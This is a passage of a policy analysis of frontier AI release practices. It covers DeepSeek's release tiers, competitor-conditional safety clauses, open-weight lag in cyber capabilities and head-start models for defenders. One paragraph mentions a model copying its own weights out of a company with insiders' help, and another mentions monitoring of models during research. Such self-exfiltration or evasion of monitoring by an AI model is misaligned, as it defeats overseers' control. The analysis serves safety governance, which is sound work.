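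| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the committee |

L1 is an almost purely marginal test. DeepSeek's own view of what is dangerous matters less than what the least cautious open developer has already published. If another company releases an open model that is much better at hacking, the ceiling for L1 rises immediately, and DeepSeek can publish any model below it after a standard assessment.

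The red lines for L2 and L3, by contrast, describe outcomes that DeepSeek considers unacceptable whatever its rivals have done. According to Guancha, DeepSeek bases them on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework defines five types of red line by where a model is used, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do.

The tiers follow the reasoning about leaders and followers quite closely. Models that would advance the open frontier have to pass an absolute test, from which models behind it are mostly exempt. If every open developer used this policy and measured accurately, L1 releases could not start a ratchet, since each would be weaker than something already available. The frontier could advance only when a developer approved an L2 or L3 release, or when someone without such a policy published a stronger model.

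But a model can also drop to a lower tier without changing. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that scores 80 on hacking tests, when the best open model scores 70 and the best closed one 78. DeepSeek's model is in L3, and the company holds it back because it is too close to a red line. A competitor's closed model then scores 90, which puts DeepSeek's model in L2. Finally, a less cautious developer publishes an open model that scores 82. DeepSeek's model is now in L1, where the policy no longer requires the red-line analysis that led the company to hold it back, though the model is as close to the red line as before.

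DeepSeek has some protection against this. It says it will not go ahead with any release whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable, and this seems to apply to all three tiers. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng, 2026) adds that DeepSeek will record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of a release to each danger it identifies. In the example of the ten releases, a record of cumulative risk would show the 63% that ten separate measurements of 5% would hide. But DeepSeek hasn't said how much cumulative risk would be too much, so the record might not stop a release.

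The policy's effect will depend heavily on people inside the company. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analyses of safety margins. Outsiders might therefore know that DeepSeek had approved an L3 model but be unable to check how close it was to a red line. The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. DeepSeek says it will keep the people who test models separate from those who manage releases, which should help. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that voluntary commitments like these will always hold when they conflict with commercial interests.

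Even so, the policy could make a real difference if DeepSeek carries it out, because DeepSeek is one of the companies that might otherwise publish the strongest open model. The gap between the best open and closed models also limits how much the L2 tier can cover. In cybersecurity, where open models are only months behind, L2 covers only models that would narrow the gap without closing it.

### Whether defenders are ready

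Thinking Machines also began by assessing marginal risk when it decided in 2026 to publish two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company ran its own tests, had four outside organisations examine Inkling, and trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that neither model was likely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open models, partly because people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous areas.

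But the company said that staying behind the frontier was not enough. A model no more capable than its rivals can still be more dangerous if it is easier to use. Thinking Machines therefore considered whether Inkling might put existing capabilities within reach of more people by handling images and sound, or by being easy to customise or run. A comparison based only on test scores, as DeepSeek's tiers reportedly are, could miss this. For example, a model that matched the strongest open model but ran on a laptop instead of a rack of expensive chips would give many more people the same capability.

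Thinking Machines' second question is whether the rest of society is ready for the model. In cybersecurity, this means whether organisations have had time to repair their systems and can detect an attack in progress. A developer can help society prepare by letting defenders use the model first. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year may be safe to publish later, as Seger and colleagues also suggested in 2023.

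Readiness affects the ratchet because better defences can lower the risk from models that are already public. Suppose again that each release adds 5% to the risk, but that defenders reduce the total by 5% before the next one. After ten releases, the risk is about 2% lower than at the start. If defenders reduce it by only 2% each time, the risk rises by a third. The speed of releases matters as much as how much risk each one adds, because defenders need time between them.

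Readiness is still a vague standard for release. Thinking Machines says that it doesn't yet know how to measure readiness, what evidence should justify moving from one stage of release to the next, or what should make a developer stop. It also points out that giving more defenders access gives more potential attackers access. Each developer still judges readiness for itself, so the one with the most optimistic view of society's defences is likely to publish first. When Thinking Machines assessed Inkling, it noted that defenders were already dealing with models at least as strong. This is true, but it is another marginal argument, which would apply even if the defenders were coping badly.

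Developers could avoid some of these problems by publishing models that lack the dangerous capability. Thinking Machines hopes to do this by removing certain documents from the training data, especially in biology, where some knowledge comes from particular experiments and is hard to work out by reasoning. It cites research in which such filtering made models worse at dangerous tasks but not at others. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data when training gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing it, so this result doesn't contradict the research Thinking Machines cites.

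Hacking ability is probably harder to remove, because it depends on the same skills as ordinary programming. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent have nevertheless announced measures to make their advanced models less able to carry out cyberattacks, so that open releases are safer. If this works and users cannot easily train the ability back in, a developer could publish a strong general model without giving the next developer a more dangerous baseline to measure against.

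## Safety policies that loosen when a competitor releases (2023–2026)

DeepSeek decides how strictly to examine a model by comparing it with other companies' models. Some Western developers promise certain safeguards but include a *conditional clause* that lets them weaken those safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without similar ones. Like a marginal-risk test, the clause depends on what others have done, but it also changes what the developer has promised.

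### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the High level OpenAI used in its tests of gpt-oss. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Before deploying a model that reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the next level, Critical, also requires safeguards during development.

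In April 2025, OpenAI announced a clause that lets it respond if another leading developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires for that type of capability. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim, a condition it says is meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

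How strict that condition is depends on how the rival has released its model. If the rival runs a hosted service with good filters and monitoring, OpenAI's safeguards have to be better. But if the rival has published the weights of a High model, almost any hosted service with working filters is more protective, so OpenAI could remove most of its safeguards and still satisfy the condition. Only the first condition would then restrain OpenAI, and the framework doesn't define how large an increase in risk is "meaningful".

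In biology, OpenAI decides whether a model rates High under its policy by measuring how much more it helps than the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, competitors' new models can't keep raising it. But the safeguards that follow from a High rating can still depend on what rivals do.

A rival's weak safeguards could influence OpenAI's deployment decisions even without the clause. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". It reviews other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. The clause's three conditions don't apply to this review. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployment decisions but may redact them, so a rival's safeguards could affect a decision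 without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its own.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have made the public acknowledgement the clause requires, so it has probably never used the clause. It may have had little occasion to, because the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had not given one another an excuse to loosen. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy by an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that all three had decided their models might have reached the biological threshold and had added safeguards.

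When OpenAI had a model near the Critical level in 2026, it tightened its safeguards and slowed some training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published that September, rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, making it the first model to receive that rating. The 2025 framework said OpenAI expected to update the policy before any model reached that level. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the rewrite was still in progress, and the September announcement linked to the 2025 version. It is unclear whether the clause on competitors' releases will survive the rewrite.

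The clause drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online forum post, argues more broadly that the framework is not much of a commitment, partly because of how it handles the level of assurance OpenAI needs. If so, the clause may matter less than it seems, because a developer has little need for an exception to a vague promise.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

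Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its central promise was not to train more capable models unless the company could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. The promise held regardless of what competitors did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

Anthropic had broadened its exception by October 2024, six months before OpenAI announced its clause. In a footnote to the second version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge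 the overall level of risk, including from its own systems, and press the American government to regulate.

The third version, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February 2026, dropped the central promise. gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who told TIME that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued in writing that the industry's overall risk is what matters to society. It said that if a careful developer stopped alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

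Anthropic now keeps one list of what it expects to do regardless of other companies and another of recommendations for the whole industry, which it will promote but "cannot commit to following" alone. This goes further than OpenAI's conditional clause, which requires OpenAI to confirm that a rival has acted before it can lower a safeguard. Anthropic withdrew its promise merely because it thought such a situation was likely.

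The first list still contains some firm commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic will keep at least its existing level of protection on models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. That protection includes automated filters, access limits, and security for the model weights. For models that could carry out high-stakes sabotage, Anthropic promises to describe their capabilities and how it monitors them.

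Anthropic seems to have kept the promises it could afford to honour alone, which are not necessarily the ones that would achieve the most if no other developer made them. Filtering costs far less than halting the training of new models, and it inconveniences few customers. But once anyone has published a model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, Anthropic's filters do little to keep that help from people who want it. For that reason, one might expect Anthropic to make its filtering commitment conditional before any other.

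Anthropic now relies more on disclosure in place of the old promise. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and produces risk reports. Since April 2026, the trust that helps oversee the company has been able to request outside reviews of those reports and approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that none of this blocks an unsafe release. He reads the policy as committing Anthropic to safety only while it is in the lead. Otherwise, on his reading, it plans to at least match competitors with strong safety measures, but won't delay if it still falls short after considerable effort.

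Anthropic has since gone beyond the commitments on its first list. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November. A policy's wording is therefore an imperfect guide to what a developer will do, because the developer may be more careful than it promised or may rewrite a promise before it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic revised the third version of its policy four times between February and July 2026, mostly in small ways.

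### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind set a looser condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that some precautions have much less social value unless every relevant developer takes them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. A rival's failure to adopt a comparable policy could be enough to meet this condition, even without a dangerous release.

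Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, has a condition of this kind in its definitions. Meta reserved its most serious rating for a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to cause a catastrophe, so a model may not qualify if a competitor's model already enables the same thing. OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly informed its own criteria, but OpenAI suggested 2021 as the point of comparison, which made its version harder for rivals to shift.

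| Policy | Trigger | What the developer may relax | What it must disclose | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Safeguards for that type of capability | The change, and evidence that OpenAI is still stricter than the rival | None |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Required safeguards | The overall level of risk, including its own | None |
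| Anthropic, 2026 | None needed | Anything on the industry-wide list | Risk reports and a roadmap, in any case | Not applicable |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | Its adoption of its own protocols | Nothing specific | None |

### An exemption for models that aren't worth stealing

METR's sample policy contains a related exemption, which applies to security rather than deployment. METR wrote the policy in August 2025 as a template for an imaginary developer and based it mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR says the policy doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal one.

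Under the template, the developer needs strong security for its weights only if it has a model at least as capable as every open-weight model. If a better model is free to download, a thief gains little by stealing a worse one. The summary of an earlier version had no such exemption and called for security that would stop most malicious attackers.

This is a good use of the argument that availability is what matters, because the developer isn't adding a service or publishing anything, and even if its security fails, attackers get something weaker than they already have. The template also seems to avoid the weakness in DeepSeek's tiers, where a model can move to a less demanding tier when a rival releases a better one. Once a model qualifies for strong security, the developer must maintain that security until it deletes or publishes the weights, with no exception for a model that open models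 later overtake.

The template still has two gaps. First, it compares models' capabilities without specifying which capabilities. A model that is behind the best open model in general but ahead in biology would still be worth stealing, and a developer that looked only at overall rankings might leave it exposed. Second, METR also wants strong security to stop a model from copying its own weights out of the company, and to stop insiders from helping it. The danger from an escaped model depends on what that particular model does, so the existence of a better open model is less reassuring.

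The template also allows less thorough testing of models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The developer must know the older model well, have no reason to think it poses an unacceptable risk, and find no important differences between the two. An older model generally qualifies if it passed a full assessment or was on the market before 10 July 2025. If it later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another model for comparison or carry out the full assessment. OpenAI's clause has no equivalent step, so if a rival restored its safeguards after OpenAI had lowered its own, the clause wouldn't require OpenAI to raise them again.

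### From one risky service to three

In the earlier example, only the 10% developer released the system with a 5% chance of serious harm. Suppose the 1% and 3% developers have conditional clauses. The 10% developer's release triggers them, both rivals follow, and customers can choose among three risky services instead of one. The clauses don't change the effective threshold, which was already 10%. Whether they add harm depends on the kind of harm and on how the first developer released its system.

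If the competitor published its model's weights, the clauses lead to very little additional misuse. An attacker can already run that model without filters or supervision, and has no reason to prefer a hosted service that keeps records and might report its users.

If the first developer to release offers only hosted access, the other two services can add a lot of risk. Suppose the first service stops 80% of attackers before they do any harm. If the other two open with equally good safeguards, an attacker who fails at one can try the next, and the share who succeed somewhere rises from 20% to 49% (1 − 0.8³). Even if the two followers each stop 90%, the share is 35%. So a developer can keep its promise to be more protective than its rival and still make successful attacks much more common. These figures assume that the three services fail independently. If the same trick works on all of them,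 the increase is smaller.

OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should rule out this case, if OpenAI notices the problem. But a rival triggers the clause whether it has published its model's weights, opened a supervised service, or only built the model. A better clause would distinguish between these situations, because only published weights make the followers' safeguards largely irrelevant to a determined attacker.

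For harms that grow with each deployment, the total harm depends on what customers do. In the earlier hospital example, holding back led to 10 to 30 dangerous recommendations a month, depending on how many customers switched to the 10% developer. If their policies have conditional clauses, the two cautious developers release too instead of holding back, either with the same error rate or with safeguards that halve it.

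| What the two cautious developers do | All their customers would wait | Half would switch | All would switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Follow with the same error rate | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Follow with half the error rate | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Following is never better than holding back if the error rate stays the same, but it can be if the error rate is lower, because it keeps hospitals away from the worst service. If a fraction *s* of the customers would switch, holding back leads to 10 + 20*s* dangerous recommendations a month. If the followers' safeguards leave a fraction *r* of the errors, following leads to 10 + 20*r*. Following is therefore safer only when *r* is less than *s*.

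This test is stricter than requiring the follower to be more protective than the rival, which only means *r* must be less than 1. If a fifth of the hospitals would switch, a follower would have to remove more than four fifths of the errors to do any good. A developer could estimate *s* by asking its customers, and might well find that many would prefer to wait.

The chance of an accident in which a model itself does something catastrophic also grows with the number of services. If each of the three services had an independent 5% chance of causing such an accident, the chance of at least one would be about 14%.

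### Does a conditional clause spread the lowest standard?

The main objection to conditional clauses is that they let the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone. If one company released a risky system while the others held back, its customers, investors and regulators could see that it was the exception. Conditional clauses allow the others to follow, which soon makes the practice look normal.

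Clauses that loosen a policy when a competitor releases also spread honest mistakes, because a developer that treats a rival's release only as a trigger ignores its own evidence that the rival was wrong. In the earlier model of the unilateralist's curse, the chance that at least one of five developers releases a harmful system stays at 58% if the other four always follow the first to release. But the average number of developers that release one rises from 0.8 to 2.9.

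Defenders of the clauses reply that an unconditional promise only removes a careful company from the market, and that its customers then buy from a careless one, which gains revenue to train its next model. Precautions can also take substantial computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* put the amount needed for the company's new monitoring during research at roughly 20% of what it took to run the monitored models. A rival without such monitoring does not need that extra computing power.

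This reply is strongest for a promise like the one Anthropic made in 2023, since a company that stops training will soon have nothing competitive to sell. It is weaker for narrow safeguards, because a company that refuses to help with pathogens, whatever its rivals do, loses few customers and stays in the market. Anthropic's current policy makes roughly this distinction, and developers could keep many more of their narrow promises unconditional without going out of business.

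The reply is also in tension with itself, because if the weakest protections really decided everything, a careful developer's safeguards would make no difference and it would do no good by staying in business. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build AI. That is a good reason to keep careful companies in the market, and an equally good reason for them to remain careful. A company that stays by copying a rival's weaker safeguards gives up most of the benefit of its presence, apart from its safety research and its influence on governments.

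Another defence of the clauses is that they might prevent the first careless release. In the earlier example of two companies, if one promises to be careful whatever happens, the other does better by being careless, getting 5 a year instead of 4. Suppose instead that the first company has a conditional clause and takes a year to respond. The careless company then gets 5 in the first year but only 1 in the second, when both are careless, for a total of 6 compared with 8 for two careful years. The threat that the first company will also become careless removes the other's reason to start, much as Askell and colleagues expect when companies deal with each other repeatedly.

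The threat to follow a less cautious rival deters it only if it is racing reluctantly. A developer that is content with the risk, as Stability AI seems to have been in 2022, may not care if others follow, and may even welcome it because it will no longer stand out. The threat also has to be large enough to hurt the rival. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival makes its clause safer once the rival has weakened its safeguards, but weakens the threat because the rival keeps part of its advantage.

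Conditional clauses can also fail in the opposite way. Two companies might each wrongly believe that the other had dropped its safeguards, and both would then loosen their own. The requirement to confirm the facts first is therefore one of the more valuable parts of OpenAI's clause, although a company cannot easily inspect a rival's safeguards from outside, particularly on an unreleased model. Google DeepMind's condition has no such requirement.

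These policies are voluntary, so even a developer without such a clause can rewrite its policy when a rival moves ahead. Anthropic rewrote its policy before any rival had forced it to. A published clause at least commits the developer to conditions in advance. If OpenAI ever used its clause openly, it would have to announce that another company's weak safeguards had led it to lower its own. Governments and customers might not otherwise learn this until after an accident.

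## How much time a cautious developer can gain by holding back (2026)

Even if a developer holds back a dangerous model regardless of what its rivals do, a less cautious rival can still release a comparable one later. That rival decides whether the capability spreads, but it has to build the model first, so more cautious developers still affect when the capability spreads and what defenders have done by then. If a model is good at finding software flaws, a few months might be enough to repair the worst of them.

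### Waiting for the first of several rivals

Suppose five rivals would each release a comparable system as soon as they had one, and each would take two years on average to build it. A cautious developer would gain much less than two years by holding back, because the gain ends when the first rival releases its system. If a rival's chance of succeeding in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has been trying or how the others are doing, it succeeds at a rate of 0.5 per year. The five rates add up to 2.5 per year, so the first comparable system arrives after 1/2.5 = 0.4 years on average, or about five months.

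| Rivals that would release | Average wait for the first | Chance that none has arrived after six months | Chance that none has arrived after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 78% | 61% |
| 2 | 12 months | 61% | 37% |
| 5 | 4.8 months | 29% | 8% |
| 10 | 2.4 months | 8% | 1% |

Persuading one more developer to hold back adds more delay when fewer rivals are left. The average delay grows by about eight days if one of ten rivals agrees to wait, and by a year if one of two agrees.

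The arithmetic probably understates the wait, because a constant rate means that some rivals will finish very early by luck. If each rival were instead equally likely to finish at any time between 18 and 30 months, the average would still be two years, but the first of five would take 20 months on average. Rivals may also depend on the same new chips or published technique, and then they will tend to finish together.

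The cautious developer can also shorten the wait by offering a hosted service whose outputs rivals can train on, or just by announcing that it is withholding a model, as Clark suspected happened with GPT-2.

### How far behind open models are

Companies that publish their models' weights are the rivals most likely to permanently end a cautious developer's delay. Researchers estimate how far these companies lag behind closed developers by finding the closed model whose performance an open model matches and comparing the two release dates.

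The research group Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier with an index that combines many benchmarks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a separate Epoch index for cybersecurity, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the overall lag in days. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), run their own tests. AISI published its first estimate in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and a newer result in December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

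| Capability | Source | Open model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Epoch AI | Average of the best since January 2026 | 4 |
| Overall | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | 8 |
| Overall | CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June) | 6 |
| Overall | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Cybersecurity, separate skills | AISI | GLM-5.2 (June) | 4 |
| Cybersecurity, whole attacks | AISI | GLM-5.2 (June) | Just under 7 |
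| Cybersecurity | Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 (August) | 6–7 |
| Cybersecurity, whole attacks | AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | About 5 |

In cybersecurity, a frontier developer can expect open models to catch up in roughly four to seven months. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, and its December result suggests that the shorter gap has broadly held since July.

The overall estimates vary more, partly because the tests differ. CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 included two tests that the developer could not have trained on. Companies can tune their models to public benchmarks, so private tests may show a longer lag.

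The estimated lag also depends on how it is measured. A forum post, *how far behind are open models*, measures the time between a closed model reaching a given score and the first open model reaching it. In one of its results, Kimi K2.5 was the first open model to reach the score, about ten months after a closed model did, though Kimi K2.5 itself was less than ten months behind the frontier. This measure is more useful to a cautious developer, which wants to know how long its own model's abilities will stay out of public hands.

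The lag also depends on the ability. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 then beat every American model at designing web pages, in a ranking based on human preferences. But it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, and The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* describes it as far behind on them. Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the model was about six months behind overall, and at least four.

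Kimi K3 was clearly weaker at hacking than the best American models. The two government institutes tested it together before its weights came out, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best models, but it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker who can try ten times may care more about the best attempt than about the average.

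AISI warns against applying its estimates to anything but hacking, so a developer can't use them to predict how soon an open model will match its own model in biology. The estimated lags may also be slightly too long, because AISI did not tune its tests to get the most out of the open models.

A model that is a few months behind can be much less capable. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could reliably complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind the leader can handle tasks about a third to a half as long. Progress has since been faster, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

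When an open substitute arrives, it may be much cheaper to use. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. For amateurs, the size of the model is a bigger obstacle than the price. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year. A cautious developer may therefore delay amateurs for longer than the largest open models lag behind the frontier.

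### The restricted releases of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. The partners used it to look for vulnerabilities. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser this way before the model's public release. That was roughly ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6.

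OpenAI opened a comparable hosted model, GPT-5.5, to developers the same month, on 23 April. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4. Anthropic's restraint therefore kept this level of skill from paying customers for a few weeks at most. But OpenAI could still monitor how customers used GPT-5.5 and cut off anyone who misused it.

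Open-weight models took longer to catch up. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. Kimi K3, whose weights came out on 27 July, could do this occasionally. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Anthropic's June model, Mythos 5, on three new simulated networks. If Mythos 5 is at least as good as Mythos Preview, defenders had between three and seven months before an open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview, depending on how reliable an attacker needs the model to be.

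The US government also tried to slow some releases. It asked Anthropic to limit Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, before the companies made them more widely available. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July.

The first open model to rival the restricted models at finding vulnerabilities was Z.AI's GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August. In Z.AI's own tests it found 84.5% of a set of known vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was much worse at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. So an open model matched the restricted ones at finding flaws after two or three months, but no open model matched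 Mythos 5 at whole attacks until November.

Requests like these reach only some developers. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. American restrictions can delay the closed models they apply to, but the developer of the next Chinese open model mostly decides when to release it.

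Z.AI staged its release of GLM-5.3 but held the weights back for only two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.AI's models had already found, by the company's count, more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers run. Z.AI also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

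OpenAI's Astra is the most recent case. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's hacking capabilities in September, when it rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. In early December, AISI's newest results still showed the best open model level with the best closed models from June. If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open model will match the September version of Astra between January and April 2027.

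| Restricted model | Comparable hosted model | Comparable open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | GPT-5.5, the same month | Kimi K3 in July, but rarely; Kimi K3.1 Pro in November |
| Mythos 5 (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol in July, at finding flaws | GLM-5.3 in August, at finding flaws; Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, for whole attacks |
| Astra (September) | Not established | None by early December |

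Meanwhile, defenders had many flaws to fix. On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects flaws found with AI, checks them and passes them to the organisations that need to fix them. Commey notes that Gold Eagle had begun taking reports but had published nothing on how quickly anyone acted on them. In October so many critical vulnerabilities became public at once that people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw it as the point when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also thought the strain on emergency responders looked like a sign that the system was working, since more people were trying to patch the internet.

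A security fix can help attackers until users install it. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 some security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had made its 271 fixes before anyone could download GLM-5.3. A software maker that starts the same work now has to get its updates to users much faster.

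### A head start for defenders

Landolt and colleagues used game theory to work out how a developer should handle an AI model like Mythos Preview. In their game, the developer can release the AI model to everyone at once, give it to defenders some weeks before everyone else, or withhold it from both attackers and defenders.

A defender and an attacker then race over the same software flaws, and each can attempt one step a week. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also study it to learn what it repairs. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. A better AI model makes each step except shipping more likely to succeed in a given week.

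If a step has a 25% chance of success each week, it takes four weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview gives an attacker a 31% chance per week of finding a flaw and a 26% chance of turning it into an exploit, so the two steps together take 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about seven weeks. The same calculation with their other estimates gives:

| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
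|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 |

When the attacker and defender both use GPT-4o, the defender usually ships a patch before the attacker has an exploit. Better models speed up both, but they speed up the attacker more. When both use Mythos Preview, the attacker is three weeks ahead. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, the defender is ahead again.

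The full model leads to the same conclusion. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent (rising from 0.27 to 0.34 on the paper's scale), but the defender's total losses hardly change. If the attacker has to stay with Opus 4.6, the losses fall by more than a quarter. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two sides matters rather than how good their models are.

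Withholding a model from everyone outside the company creates no such gap, because defenders are stuck with the old model too. In this analysis, a cautious developer does the most good by choosing who gets access first.

The best head start for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was 24 weeks when the two sides were fighting over two flaws, and about 12 weeks when they were fighting over one. When Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates at random, some head start was better than either immediate release or permanent secrecy in 80–95% of trials, depending on the pair of models.

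The case for a head start is stronger than the case for any particular length. GPT-5.1, playing a panel of five imaginary security experts, estimated the weekly chances of success from benchmark scores. The best length also depends on how much the developer loses by delaying, which public data can't establish. Landolt and colleagues say that the calculation identifies a strategy rather than a precise duration.

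The bigger problem is that the model assumes only one developer, which can keep attackers a generation behind for as long as it likes. A rival can shorten that delay by releasing its own model. A 168-day head start for Mythos Preview would have lasted from April until September or October, but long before then, anyone could pay for GPT-5.5 or download Kimi K3. Both were imperfect substitutes, since GPT-5.5 came with monitoring and Kimi K3 was less reliable, but they would have narrowed the gap.

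### Whether defenders finish in time

Commey models the probability that defenders with early access will finish their repairs before attackers get a comparable model by another route and before the developer releases its own to everyone.

Let *μ* be the rate at which the chosen defenders finish, *λ* the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *τ* the length of the head start, all measured in years. One of the first two events happens within the head start with probability 1 − e^(−(*μ*+*λ*)*τ*). When one does, the defenders are first with probability *μ*/(*μ*+*λ*). The chance that the defenders finish in time is therefore

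*μ*/(*μ*+*λ*) · (1 − e^(−(*μ*+*λ*)*τ*))

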